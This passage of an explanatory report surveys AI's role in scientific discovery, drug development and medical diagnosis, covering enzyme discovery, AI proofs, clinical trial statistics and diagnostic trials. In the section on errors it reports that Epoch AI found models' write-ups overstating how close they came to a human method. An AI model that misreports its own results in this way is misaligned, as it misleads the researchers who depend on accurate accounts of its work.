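Laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists showed that cells produce distinct short RNAs from the array. In published data on one virus, these made up up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests they do something important. The scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. The few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA, so ART might eventually yield a useful tool, but this resemblance is weak evidence of what ART does.

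*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) nevertheless calls the work a major advance, because the AI made the discovery mostly on its own. That description was soon disputed, as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported on October 8. Whether Claude led the work depends on which parts are counted. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, read the reports and ran the laboratory tests. The agents did the whole search in between, including the detour that led to ART. The agents saved a great deal of reading, but finding out what ART does still takes experiments.

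### Materials and particle physics

In materials science, robots can take over some of those experiments. In a "self-driving laboratory", software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result determines the next choice. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that their system, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than A-Lab's software assumed. King lists automated error among the dangers of AI scientists, along with the possibility that they act directly on faulty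 or harmful reasoning in the physical world.

More recent agents are much better at the theoretical side of engineering. At Purdue University, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents short descriptions of a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has run yet.

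Particle physics is harder still, because the missing experiments are so large. Theorists can make some progress without them. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (February 2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues published a formula, first conjectured by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for how gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, scatter off one another. Since the formula follows from accepted theory, physicists could check it much as they would check a piece of mathematics. But it does not show which theory should replace the accepted one. Physicists need new data to find that out, and CERN's schedule has the Large Hadron Collider shut for an upgrade from mid-2026 until 2030.

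### Choosing what to try

When experiments are slow or expensive, a researcher with good judgement learns more from each one. Three studies from 2026 tested this kind of judgement in AI research, and their results appear to contradict each other.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

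In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

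The studies measured different things. A model might find the best settings for a known method in half as many test runs as an expert, yet never think of a new method. TasteVal rewards the first ability, while Epoch AI tested the second. Kirgis and colleagues also had people who knew the questions well judge the answers, and they could reject an answer for reasons that no score measures. The studies also tested different models, and models improve fast enough on TasteVal that a gap of a few months affects the results.

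The Epoch AI study is probably the more relevant evidence on whether AI will solve science's open problems, because such problems usually need a new idea. But it covers a single invention, and its budget was tiny compared with that of the Navier–Stokes run. A failure after thousands of dollars of experiments does not show that ten thousand agents would fail. Those agents would still have to pay to train a model each time they tested a training method, an expense the mathematicians' agents did not have.

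### What science could lose

Mathematicians value proofs partly for the ideas in them. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Alpöge's proof may well contain some, but nobody can yet tell. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at about 60,000 pages. Experts cannot make sense of the short outline either, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that it "reads like it was written by an insane person".

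Tao fears that a mostly AI-generated solution can also spoil a problem for everyone else, because work on it no longer leads to the next advance. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics in the way many people say it solved chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program only has to win, while a mathematician also wants to know why a theorem is true.

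The loss of understanding is not inevitable, however. The invariant subspace paper is five pages long. Mathematicians condensed the August result on the Riemann zeros, and a second proof later established the same bounds by a different method. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) ranked the new results by how "digested" they were. The Euler proof, which has a version that people can read, came first. But somebody has to want to do this work, and a researcher may get less credit for explaining a theorem than for proving it.

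Outside mathematics, poor understanding makes errors harder to catch. Lean rejects a false step however confidently an AI presents it, but no comparable check exists for a report on an experiment. Epoch AI found that its models' write-ups overstated how close the models had come to the human method.

Checking all AI output by hand is becoming impractical. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review of what their agents wrote in a few weeks would take months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. In October OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop".

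Credit has also become harder to assign. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes run after hearing of his progress with Alpöge. OpenAI denies that his prompts to its coding tool influenced the result. Such disputes reward researchers who establish their claims quickly. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow. The same month, more than two dozen Fields medalists declared that AI companies were harming mathematics by using mathematical problems as benchmarks.

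There is no agreement on who should be listed as the author of papers written with AI. Thousands of mathematicians have endorsed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which reserves credit and responsibility for people. Since then, OpenAI has published results under the company's name alone and Anthropic has published results under Claude's name, while Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, and Quanta Magazine believes the real share is substantially higher. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each submission and to state how much of it they understand.

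STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee's experimental rules limit each author to five submissions. Every submission is public, names its authors and needs a video in which one of them explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

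The rules make it embarrassing to submit a proof that the author can't follow, and they give reviewers a quick way to spot one. They don't guarantee that a paper is right, because an author can explain a mistaken proof fluently, perhaps from a script that an AI wrote. They also haven't stopped submissions from rising sharply. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and in November the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. With a limit of five submissions each, 333 people working alone could have produced that many.

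Another group of theory faculty wants to reduce the incentive to publish so much. According to *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, November 2026), they have urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

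## Could it cure most diseases and slow ageing?

Advocates promise more from AI in medicine than in almost any other field. But researchers find out whether a drug works by giving it to people, often for years. The dispute over the promised cures is largely about how much of that time a superhuman AI researcher could save.

### What Amodei and Hassabis predict

Amodei's 2024 essay has the most detailed list. Within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, he expects that:

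- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.
- New cases of cancer and deaths from it fall by 95% or more, though some rare cancers may persist.
- Embryo screening prevents most genetic disease, and a safer successor to CRISPR cures most of it in living people.
- Fairly simple measures prevent Alzheimer's disease, though existing damage may be very hard to reverse.
- Most mental illness becomes curable, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction.
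- Treatment improves for most other conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease.
- The human lifespan doubles to about 150 years.

The list is roughly what Amodei thinks human researchers would achieve without help in 50 to 100 years. For cancer, he notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. At that pace, the death rate would drop by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. Reaching his figure of 95% would take almost 150 years, which is longer than his 50 to 100 year estimate.

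The lifespan forecast has weaker support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". But he concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, and rich countries have few of those left to prevent. About 90% of people born in France in 1960 lived to 60, according to Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases*. Another doubling would require slowing ageing, and nobody has shown that any treatment does this in people. Amodei points to drugs that extend rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50% and to turtles that live 200 years. Marcus's *F Cancer* calls Amodei's lifespan claims deluded.

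Amodei repeated the general forecast on September 23, 2026, while sharing the news of the ART enzyme system. He said that researchers could cure most diseases within five to ten years if they used AI at every stage of their work, as the Chinese news site Sina reported in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). He went further in a November video for investors in Anthropic's stock-market listing, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026). In 2024 he counted from the arrival of powerful AI, but here he counts from the present. In their letter to the same investors, the founders say only that AI could "potentially" cure such diseases.

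Hassabis's forecast for the next decade goes further than Amodei's and covers all disease. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied to Amodei that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years is impossible. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (2026) that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such forecasts as "complete BS". Leiden says Vertex evaluated about 50 AI firms, and none of them produced a viable drug independently. That is a poor record, but those firms' products were much more limited than the system Amodei has in mind.

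### A virtual biologist and its tools

Amodei describes an AI "virtual biologist" that would run the whole research process. He expects it to do the most good by inventing general tools, because one tool can help against many diseases.

CRISPR shows how one method could be adapted to treat many diseases. An ordinary drug is designed for one target in the body, so developers have to start again for another. With CRISPR, researchers can change a short guide sequence to make the same machinery cut DNA somewhere else. In 2025 a team developed a CRISPR treatment for a single infant in six months, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026). Works in Progress suggests that regulators could approve a method of delivering such therapies into cells, then let developers swap in new sequences without a new approval each time. This could greatly help people with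 rare genetic diseases, 95% of which have no approved treatment.

For mental illness, Amodei expects progress from new drugs and genetics, from tools that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, from AI researchers' ideas about how networks learn, and from better behavioural therapy. He admits he is no expert in psychiatric disease. He argues mainly that science would probably solve these illnesses within a century even without advanced AI.

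Critics doubt that intelligence can make up for missing data. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) points out that cancer is more than 200 diseases, and that no cancer dataset is comparable to the protein data used to train AlphaFold. Researchers also can't watch a tumour cell evolve in detail, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. Amodei would reply that an AI working as a virtual biologist can gather the missing data, but it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

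### From target to patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein that a disease depends on. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. They then run clinical trials in three phases, mainly for safety in Phase 1, for first signs of an effect in Phase 2, and for proof in large groups in Phase 3. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the results. If it approves the drug, somebody has to make it and get it to patients.

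Drug development takes four to seven years before clinical trials begin, according to Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*. OpenAI's paper gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development and a range of 12 to 15 years for the whole drug development process.

| Step | Time now | What AI could shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target and a molecule, test it in cells and animals | 4 to 7 years | Reading, design, choice of experiments | Growth of cells and animals |
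| Test the drug in people | 8.3 years | Trial design, recruitment, paperwork | The course of the disease, the appearance of side effects |
| Regulator's review | About 10 months | Analysis of the data | Weighing benefits against risks |
| Manufacture and delivery | Months to decades | Planning and logistics | Factories, funding, clinics |

AI currently helps most at the start of drug development. But Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) notes that biotechnology companies usually apply it to one small part of the process, such as screening molecules faster.

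Trefethen and Dattani, who host a podcast on medical innovation, tell a story about the schizophrenia drug xanomeline-trospium that shows how cleverness and human data depend on each other. In the 1990s, researchers tested xanomeline against Alzheimer's. It did little for patients' memory but reduced their hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers shelved it. Other researchers later worked out that the drug acted on similar receptors in the brain and the gut, and added trospium, which blocks the effect outside the brain. The FDA approved the combination in 2024. An AI might have thought of adding trospium decades earlier, but it would have been less likely to predict the effect on hallucinations, which doctors noticed because patients were taking the drug.

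Much of the delay during trials is administrative. Each hospital has to review the plan, negotiate a contract, get ethics approval and train staff, which takes months. About half of all trials recruit fewer people than planned, and only one in five finishes on time. Around a third of the cost goes on checking data by hand against paper records, which the FDA advises against. AI could take over much of this work. Anthropic's founders say that AI cuts the time needed to write trial reports from months to minutes, and OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools would shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. A 20% cut would reduce that phase from 8.3 years to 6.6.

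AI has less room to improve the drug itself at this point, because the molecule can no longer change. Owl Posting describes a case in which an AI spots that some patients may be at higher risk. Such advice is more useful before the trial starts, because excluding those patients later means amending the trial plan, retraining staff and notifying regulators, which takes three to six months and costs at least $150,000.

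### Eroom's law

Better tools have not made drug development cheaper so far. In 2012 the biotechnologist Jack Scannell and colleagues described a pattern they called Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Eroom's law, the cost of bringing a new drug to market, after inflation, doubles about every nine years:

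C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/9)

Here C₀ is the cost at the start and t is the number of years since. After 57 years, the cost is about 80 times higher. OpenAI's paper reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Meanwhile, DNA sequencing became about a billion times better.

One possible explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first, though Works in Progress suggests this probably isn't the main reason, given how much the tools have improved. It gives more weight to the "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to beat the best existing one, which may also be a cheap generic. As treatments improve, the differences between new and existing drugs get smaller, and detecting them takes larger or longer trials. Trials have also become more bureaucratic. Completing all the phases took six years on average in the 1970s and eight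 to nine in the 2010s.

Eroom's law is a good reason to doubt that faster discovery alone will bring many more cures. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, who expects AI to help developers choose better drugs as well as find them faster. Better choices matter because only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach approval, or about one in 13, according to OpenAI's paper.

If an AI could instantly find a promising molecule for any disease, developing a drug would take 8.3 years rather than 12 to 15, but developers would still have to test 13 candidates in trials for each one approved. If discovery instead took as long as it does now but half of the candidates entering trials succeeded, a hundred of them would yield 50 drugs rather than eight. The cost per drug would also fall, though less than sixfold, because many failures drop out before the expensive Phase 3.

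Neither change shortens the trials. At the median pace, a drug must enter Phase 1 by about mid-2028 to reach patients within ten years of Amodei's November statement. Cancer could be a relic of the past within those ten years only if the cures are nearly ready for testing or trials become much faster.

### Do better drugs pass trials faster?

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. When a drug works very well, they can tell sooner. Regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a typical AI-designed drug to take about a year.

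The statistics partly support him. For many trials that compare two groups, a rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by how widely patients vary (the standard deviation). A trial of a weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a trial of a drug four times as effective needs about 25.

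Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for more and faster trials, thinks Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Her *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) uses the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of its Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough patients to break a bone. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

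This shows that a high success rate doesn't guarantee a quick trial, but an extremely effective drug could be tested on fewer patients. Suppose 2% of patients break a bone each year. To show that a drug prevents 30% of fractures, researchers would need about 14,500 patients for a year. If the drug prevented all fractures, about 1,000 would be enough, because ten fractures in one group of 500 and none in the other would hardly ever happen by chance.

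A small trial provides little evidence about safety, though. If none of 500 treated patients has a side effect, researchers can be fairly confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 170 people, which isn't enough assurance for a drug that millions will take. Some harms also take years to appear, however well the drug works. The COVID vaccines had the further advantage that infections were common, so trials produced results quickly.

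In *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026), Teslo also argues that early trials teach researchers things they could not have learned elsewhere, and traces the history of CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. The first modified cells killed tumour cells in the laboratory. Small studies, usually with fewer than ten people, showed that the cells also recognised the cancer in patients but soon died off, so researchers added a second activation signal. In a patient in a study published in 2011, the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold. For children and young adults with a severe form of leukaemia, five-year survival eventually rose from 10–20% to about 55–60%.

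The case also partly supports Amodei. Immunologists had known for decades that such cells need a second signal, so a better designer might have included it from the start. But the strength of the effect surprised even the therapy's designers, and they could not have learned the right dose from reading.

Amodei and Teslo now agree on more than their dispute suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei accepts that without reform AI would overload the approval system. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients. Teslo wants more small trials in people, and recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. Trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, according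 to informal interviews with people in the industry.

The better the simulations predict results in patients, the further regulators can follow Amodei. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes that regulators test the models against real outcomes and still require a randomised trial when nothing else can resolve the uncertainty. By that standard, the first drugs from a virtual biologist would need ordinary trials, because nobody would yet know how reliable its predictions were.

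### Ageing

Trials of drugs for ageing are the hardest to speed up. Teslo says that proving an effect on lifespan would mean following many people for decades. That is probably true of a drug that people have to start taking in middle age, when few die each year. A trial in older people could be quicker. Suppose 10,000 people in their seventies take part, half of them get the drug, and 2.5% of the others die each year. If the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, researchers would need to record about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Recording that many would take almost three years.

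The gain would be modest. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so cutting it by a fifth is like being about two and a half years younger. Nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 this way within a decade, because someone who started treatment at 75 in 2036 would not turn 150 until 2111.

Both Amodei and Teslo therefore want surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, as cholesterol can for heart attacks. For ageing, a blood test might show within months whether a drug is working. But a drug could improve the measurement and nothing else, just as dyeing grey hair hides a sign of age without lengthening life.

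AI could search stored blood samples from people whom researchers have followed for decades and find the markers that best predict death. Showing that changing a marker postpones death would still require trials in which some participants die. Even for osteoporosis, where bone density is the obvious marker, Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept it. Much of the delay came from a lack of funding and from trial data being scattered among companies, problems that a more intelligent system would not automatically fix.

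### Data, money and cancer

In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. One example is tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was difficult to justify. Investment in new antibiotics is also hard to justify, because doctors should use them sparingly and companies therefore sell few.

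Marcus agrees with much of this but thinks better algorithms would help more than Javorsky suggests. Biologists don't understand the body well enough to predict which patients a drug will help, and Marcus expects such predictions to require AI that reasons far better about chemistry and biology. If he is right, intelligence is one of the bottlenecks, though not the only one.

Slow trials and bad incentives also make each other worse. A company's patent keeps running during trials, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts quick surrogate endpoints, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Better AI might widen such gaps at first, because companies would use it where they can get results soonest.

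### AI-designed drugs so far

As of mid-2026, no drug that its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market, according to Transformer. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is among the most advanced candidates. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. The company had a candidate in 18 months and began Phase 1 trials in under 30.

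*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the results of a 12-week Phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China. The researchers measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlap.

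Insilico dosed the first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026, as it announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Phase 1 began in early 2022, so although AI sped up the drug's discovery, its clinical development would still take about eight years, close to the usual 8.3.

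Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is further along. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in Phase 3. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger found the molecule mainly by simulating the physics of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Other projects have failed. Exscientia and a partner took under 12 months to design a molecule that became the first AI-designed drug to enter trials, but they dropped it after Phase 1.

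*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) collects trial results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, four succeeded, which is about the usual rate. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can safely take, but there is little sign yet that it is better at picking ones that work.

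If 88% of such drugs pass Phase 1, 40% pass Phase 2 and the usual 58% pass Phase 3, about one in five would get through all three phases. That would be a large improvement on 7.9%, but the Phase 2 rate is based on only ten drugs, far too few to be reliable. The drugs also come from older and narrower systems than the agents of 2026, and molecules designed with the newest models have not had time to complete their trials.

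### Who would get the cures?

Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI improved health in rich countries and did little for poor ones. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Public campaigns eradicated smallpox and have nearly eradicated polio, and he expects AI to plan such campaigns better. New technology could also make delivery easier. A single-dose malaria vaccine would need fewer clinic visits than treating every infection, and releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the parasite would need none. But Amodei is less confident about distribution than about invention, because of corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of new treatments.

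He also argues that once a medicine exists, it generally reaches the people who need it. The first malaria vaccine doesn't fit that claim well. According to Works in Progress, researchers developed it in the 1990s but struggled to fund each stage of testing because the families who needed it could not pay much. It came into use only a few years ago, and in the meantime malaria killed around half a million children a year. Some diseases also get hardly any research that AI could speed up. About 400,000 people are blind from trachoma, a bacterial eye infection, and spending on research into new treatments fell to zero in 2023.

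Cheaper discovery would help with such diseases, but someone would still have to pay for trials and doses. One solution is an advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine at a set price if a company develops one that works. Governments and philanthropists tried this in 2009 for pneumococcal disease, an infection that can affect the lungs and brain. The resulting vaccines have saved the lives of an estimated 700,000 children.

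Access will also depend on what kind of cures AI finds. Trefethen is most hopeful about new uses and combinations of small-molecule drugs, which factories can already make very cheaply. Gene editing and cell therapies are much harder to deliver widely. CAR-T, a cell therapy, requires a hospital to extract, re-engineer and return each patient's own cells. Several of the general tools behind Amodei's forecast are of this kind, so the most impressive cures may be the slowest to reach poor countries. Amodei expects markets to bring prices down, at least within rich countries. Pill prices have often fallen once patents expired, but a treatment that doctors must make separately for each patient has no cheap generic version.

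## Could it diagnose and treat patients better than doctors?

New drugs take years to reach patients, but better diagnosis could help people get more from existing treatments. On simulated cases, AI already diagnoses much more accurately than general doctors working alone. In real clinics it has reduced doctors' mistakes, though there is less evidence that patients end up healthier.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

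The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. King and Nori (2025) announced the first results in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* in June 2025. *Science* published a larger study on October 22, 2026, and Microsoft AI released *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) at the same time.

The test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of guessing game. The player, a doctor or an AI, first sees two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and a swollen, bleeding tonsil area that antibiotics have not helped. The player can then ask about the patient, order specific tests or give a diagnosis, which ends the case.

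A separate AI model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player requests a test that isn't in the file, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning that the diagnosis would lead to largely the same care as the published one. The researchers also add up the cost, at $300 per visit plus the price of each test.

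MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. They then debate and agree on the next step.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

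The *Science* study used 304 of the journal's cases and 325 more typical ones from emergency departments. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly and the doctors 36.1%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The scores on the emergency cases were 80.3% for MAI-DxO and 46.8% for the doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the doctors could use textbooks and online references on the journal cases, and that they scored 22% without them.

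The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. They were general practitioners and general internists working alone, while hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). In the 2025 version, 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. Even so, most patients see a generalist first, and many places have no specialist to refer them to.

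Most of the accuracy of Microsoft's MAI-DxO comes from the underlying model. In 2025 o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with MAI-DxO, which cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. MAI-DxO helped weaker models more. A hospital that used a strong general model without MAI-DxO might therefore diagnose nearly as well but order many unnecessary tests.

### What simulated cases leave out

Every patient in the journal cases has something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system wrongly diagnoses disease in healthy people. The emergency cases only partly solve this problem, because all of those patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Suppose five in 1,000 people with headaches have a dangerous condition. A system that catches all five but wrongly suspects 5% of the others would also send about 50 people with harmless headaches for scans.

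The Gatekeeper is also easier to question than most patients, because it answers in clinical language and forgets nothing. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, Lapid (2026) reports that Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older multiple-choice tests by saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". But the new test doesn't check whether an AI can get a clear history from somebody who is frightened, confused or embarrassed. It also leaves out the pain and danger of medical tests and the wait for results.

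Tests on real hospital records avoid some of these problems but have others. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes MIRA, an AI agent that matched the hospital's recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. The rate ranged from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. However, the cases covered only eight diseases, and recorded diagnoses can be wrong or incomplete. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on another study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right for 67% of emergency patients, compared with 55% for physicians. That gap is much smaller than the one Microsoft reported, though the studies used different models and measures of success.

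Judging a model only by its final answer can also miss weaker reasoning along the way. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found language models did well at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a patient might have. Doctors depend on that list early on to decide which diseases to test for.

Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will have real patients talk to MAI-DxO and will compare its assessments with physicians'.

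### Trials in real clinics

The largest published test of a language model in everyday care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Most primary care in Kenya comes from clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

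AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, and yellow offers advice that the officer can ignore. Red interrupts the officer with a warning, for example when the officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. The officer has to read the warning but still makes the decision.

Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This means one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with the tool, and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Penda's safety reports contained no cases where the tool's advice actively caused harm.

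The effect on patients is less clear. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting such a small difference would require roughly 25,000 patients in each group, and Penda reached fewer than 8,000. Many minor illnesses also clear up whatever the clinician does. The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the physicians.

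The tool also had little effect until Penda changed how people worked. In the first month, officers who saw red warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues whose warnings the tool recorded but didn't show. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a coach in each clinic and told officers how they compared with their peers.

Breast screening, where the AI is a specialised image reader, provides stronger evidence about patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that screening with AI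 detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit. Researchers therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often aggressive. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without. The AI did no worse and saved a lot of work, but the trial was too small to show that it did better.

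### Automation bias and loss of skill

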